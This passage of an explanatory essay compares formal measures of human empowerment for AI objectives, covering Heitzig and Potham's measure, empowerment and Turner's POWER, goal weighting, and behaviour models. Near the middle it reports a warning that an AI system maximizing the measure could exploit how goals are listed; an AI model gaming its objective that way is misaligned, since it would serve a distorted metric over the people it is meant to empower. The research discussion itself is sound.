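With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks [0, 0.5] higher, as empowerment does, because that menu offers one of the dishes for certain. But the two measures differ on menus with only one lottery. Empowerment is 0 whether that lottery is certain chicken or an even chance of steak or chicken, while Heitzig and Potham's measure is 0 for certain chicken and −1 for the even chance.

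Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with the ζ = 1 measure in 1,000 random 50-state environments. In every state, a person could choose between eight actions with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. These environments favoured agreement because they contained nothing like the useless switches.

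### Equal counting as a prior

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that Heitzig and Potham's measure "carries no prior", meaning that the AI system doesn't need any belief about which goal the person has. But they also show that we can interpret the measure as if it had a uniform prior. If we draw a goal g uniformly at random from a list of N goals and treat C(g)^ζ as the probability of success with that goal, then the overall probability of success is the effective number of goals divided by N. With ζ = 2, success could mean attaining the goal in both of two independent attempts.

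So even a measure that violates independence can weigh goals equally, as a uniform distribution would. But it can't rank menus by the average chance of attaining a goal, whatever distribution we use. Heitzig and Potham count goals equally because of an axiom that the names of the goals shouldn't matter, so the equal weights don't show that they believe all goals are equally likely.

Counting goals equally also makes the result depend on how we list them. Suppose the list contains "cut taxes" once but "build a road" ten times, with a different route each time. The effective number of goals is then ten for an office that can build any one of the roads, and one for an office that can cut taxes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges this kind of distortion and suggests making every state of the world a goal. This removes the separate list, but the weights then depend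 on how finely the model divides the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system maximizing the measure could exploit the choice of goals.

### What people would actually do

POWER assumes the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a plan under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore define another version of POWER that uses the plans an agent would actually follow.

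Heitzig and Potham also model how people behave. Suppose a person picks the option they want ten times as often as any other single option, and ζ is 2.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 91% | 1.65 |
| 9 | 56% | 2.78 |
| 20 | 34% | 2.38 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.84 |

This person does best with nine options and does worse with a hundred than with one. As with the minister's thousand legal instruments, this violates monotonicity if the menu lists everything the person could choose, but not if it lists only what they would reliably achieve.

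A faulty interface shows how much this choice of description matters. Suppose someone rewires a remote control so that each button does what another button should do. The menu and its POWER stay the same because a person who knew the new arrangement could still get every result, but a person who trusts the labels gets none of the results they want. In a two-goal example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, this kind of rewiring lowers the chance of attaining each goal from 90% to 0%.

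A model of behaviour predicts what someone would do if they had a given goal, but not how likely they are to have it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that an AI system could also form beliefs about people's actual goals and update those beliefs as it learns more. The equally weighted sum over goals would then become an expected value under those beliefs. If ζ = 1 and the person always chooses well, this would again be an additive representation, but its goal distribution would come from evidence about the person rather than from a ranking of menus.
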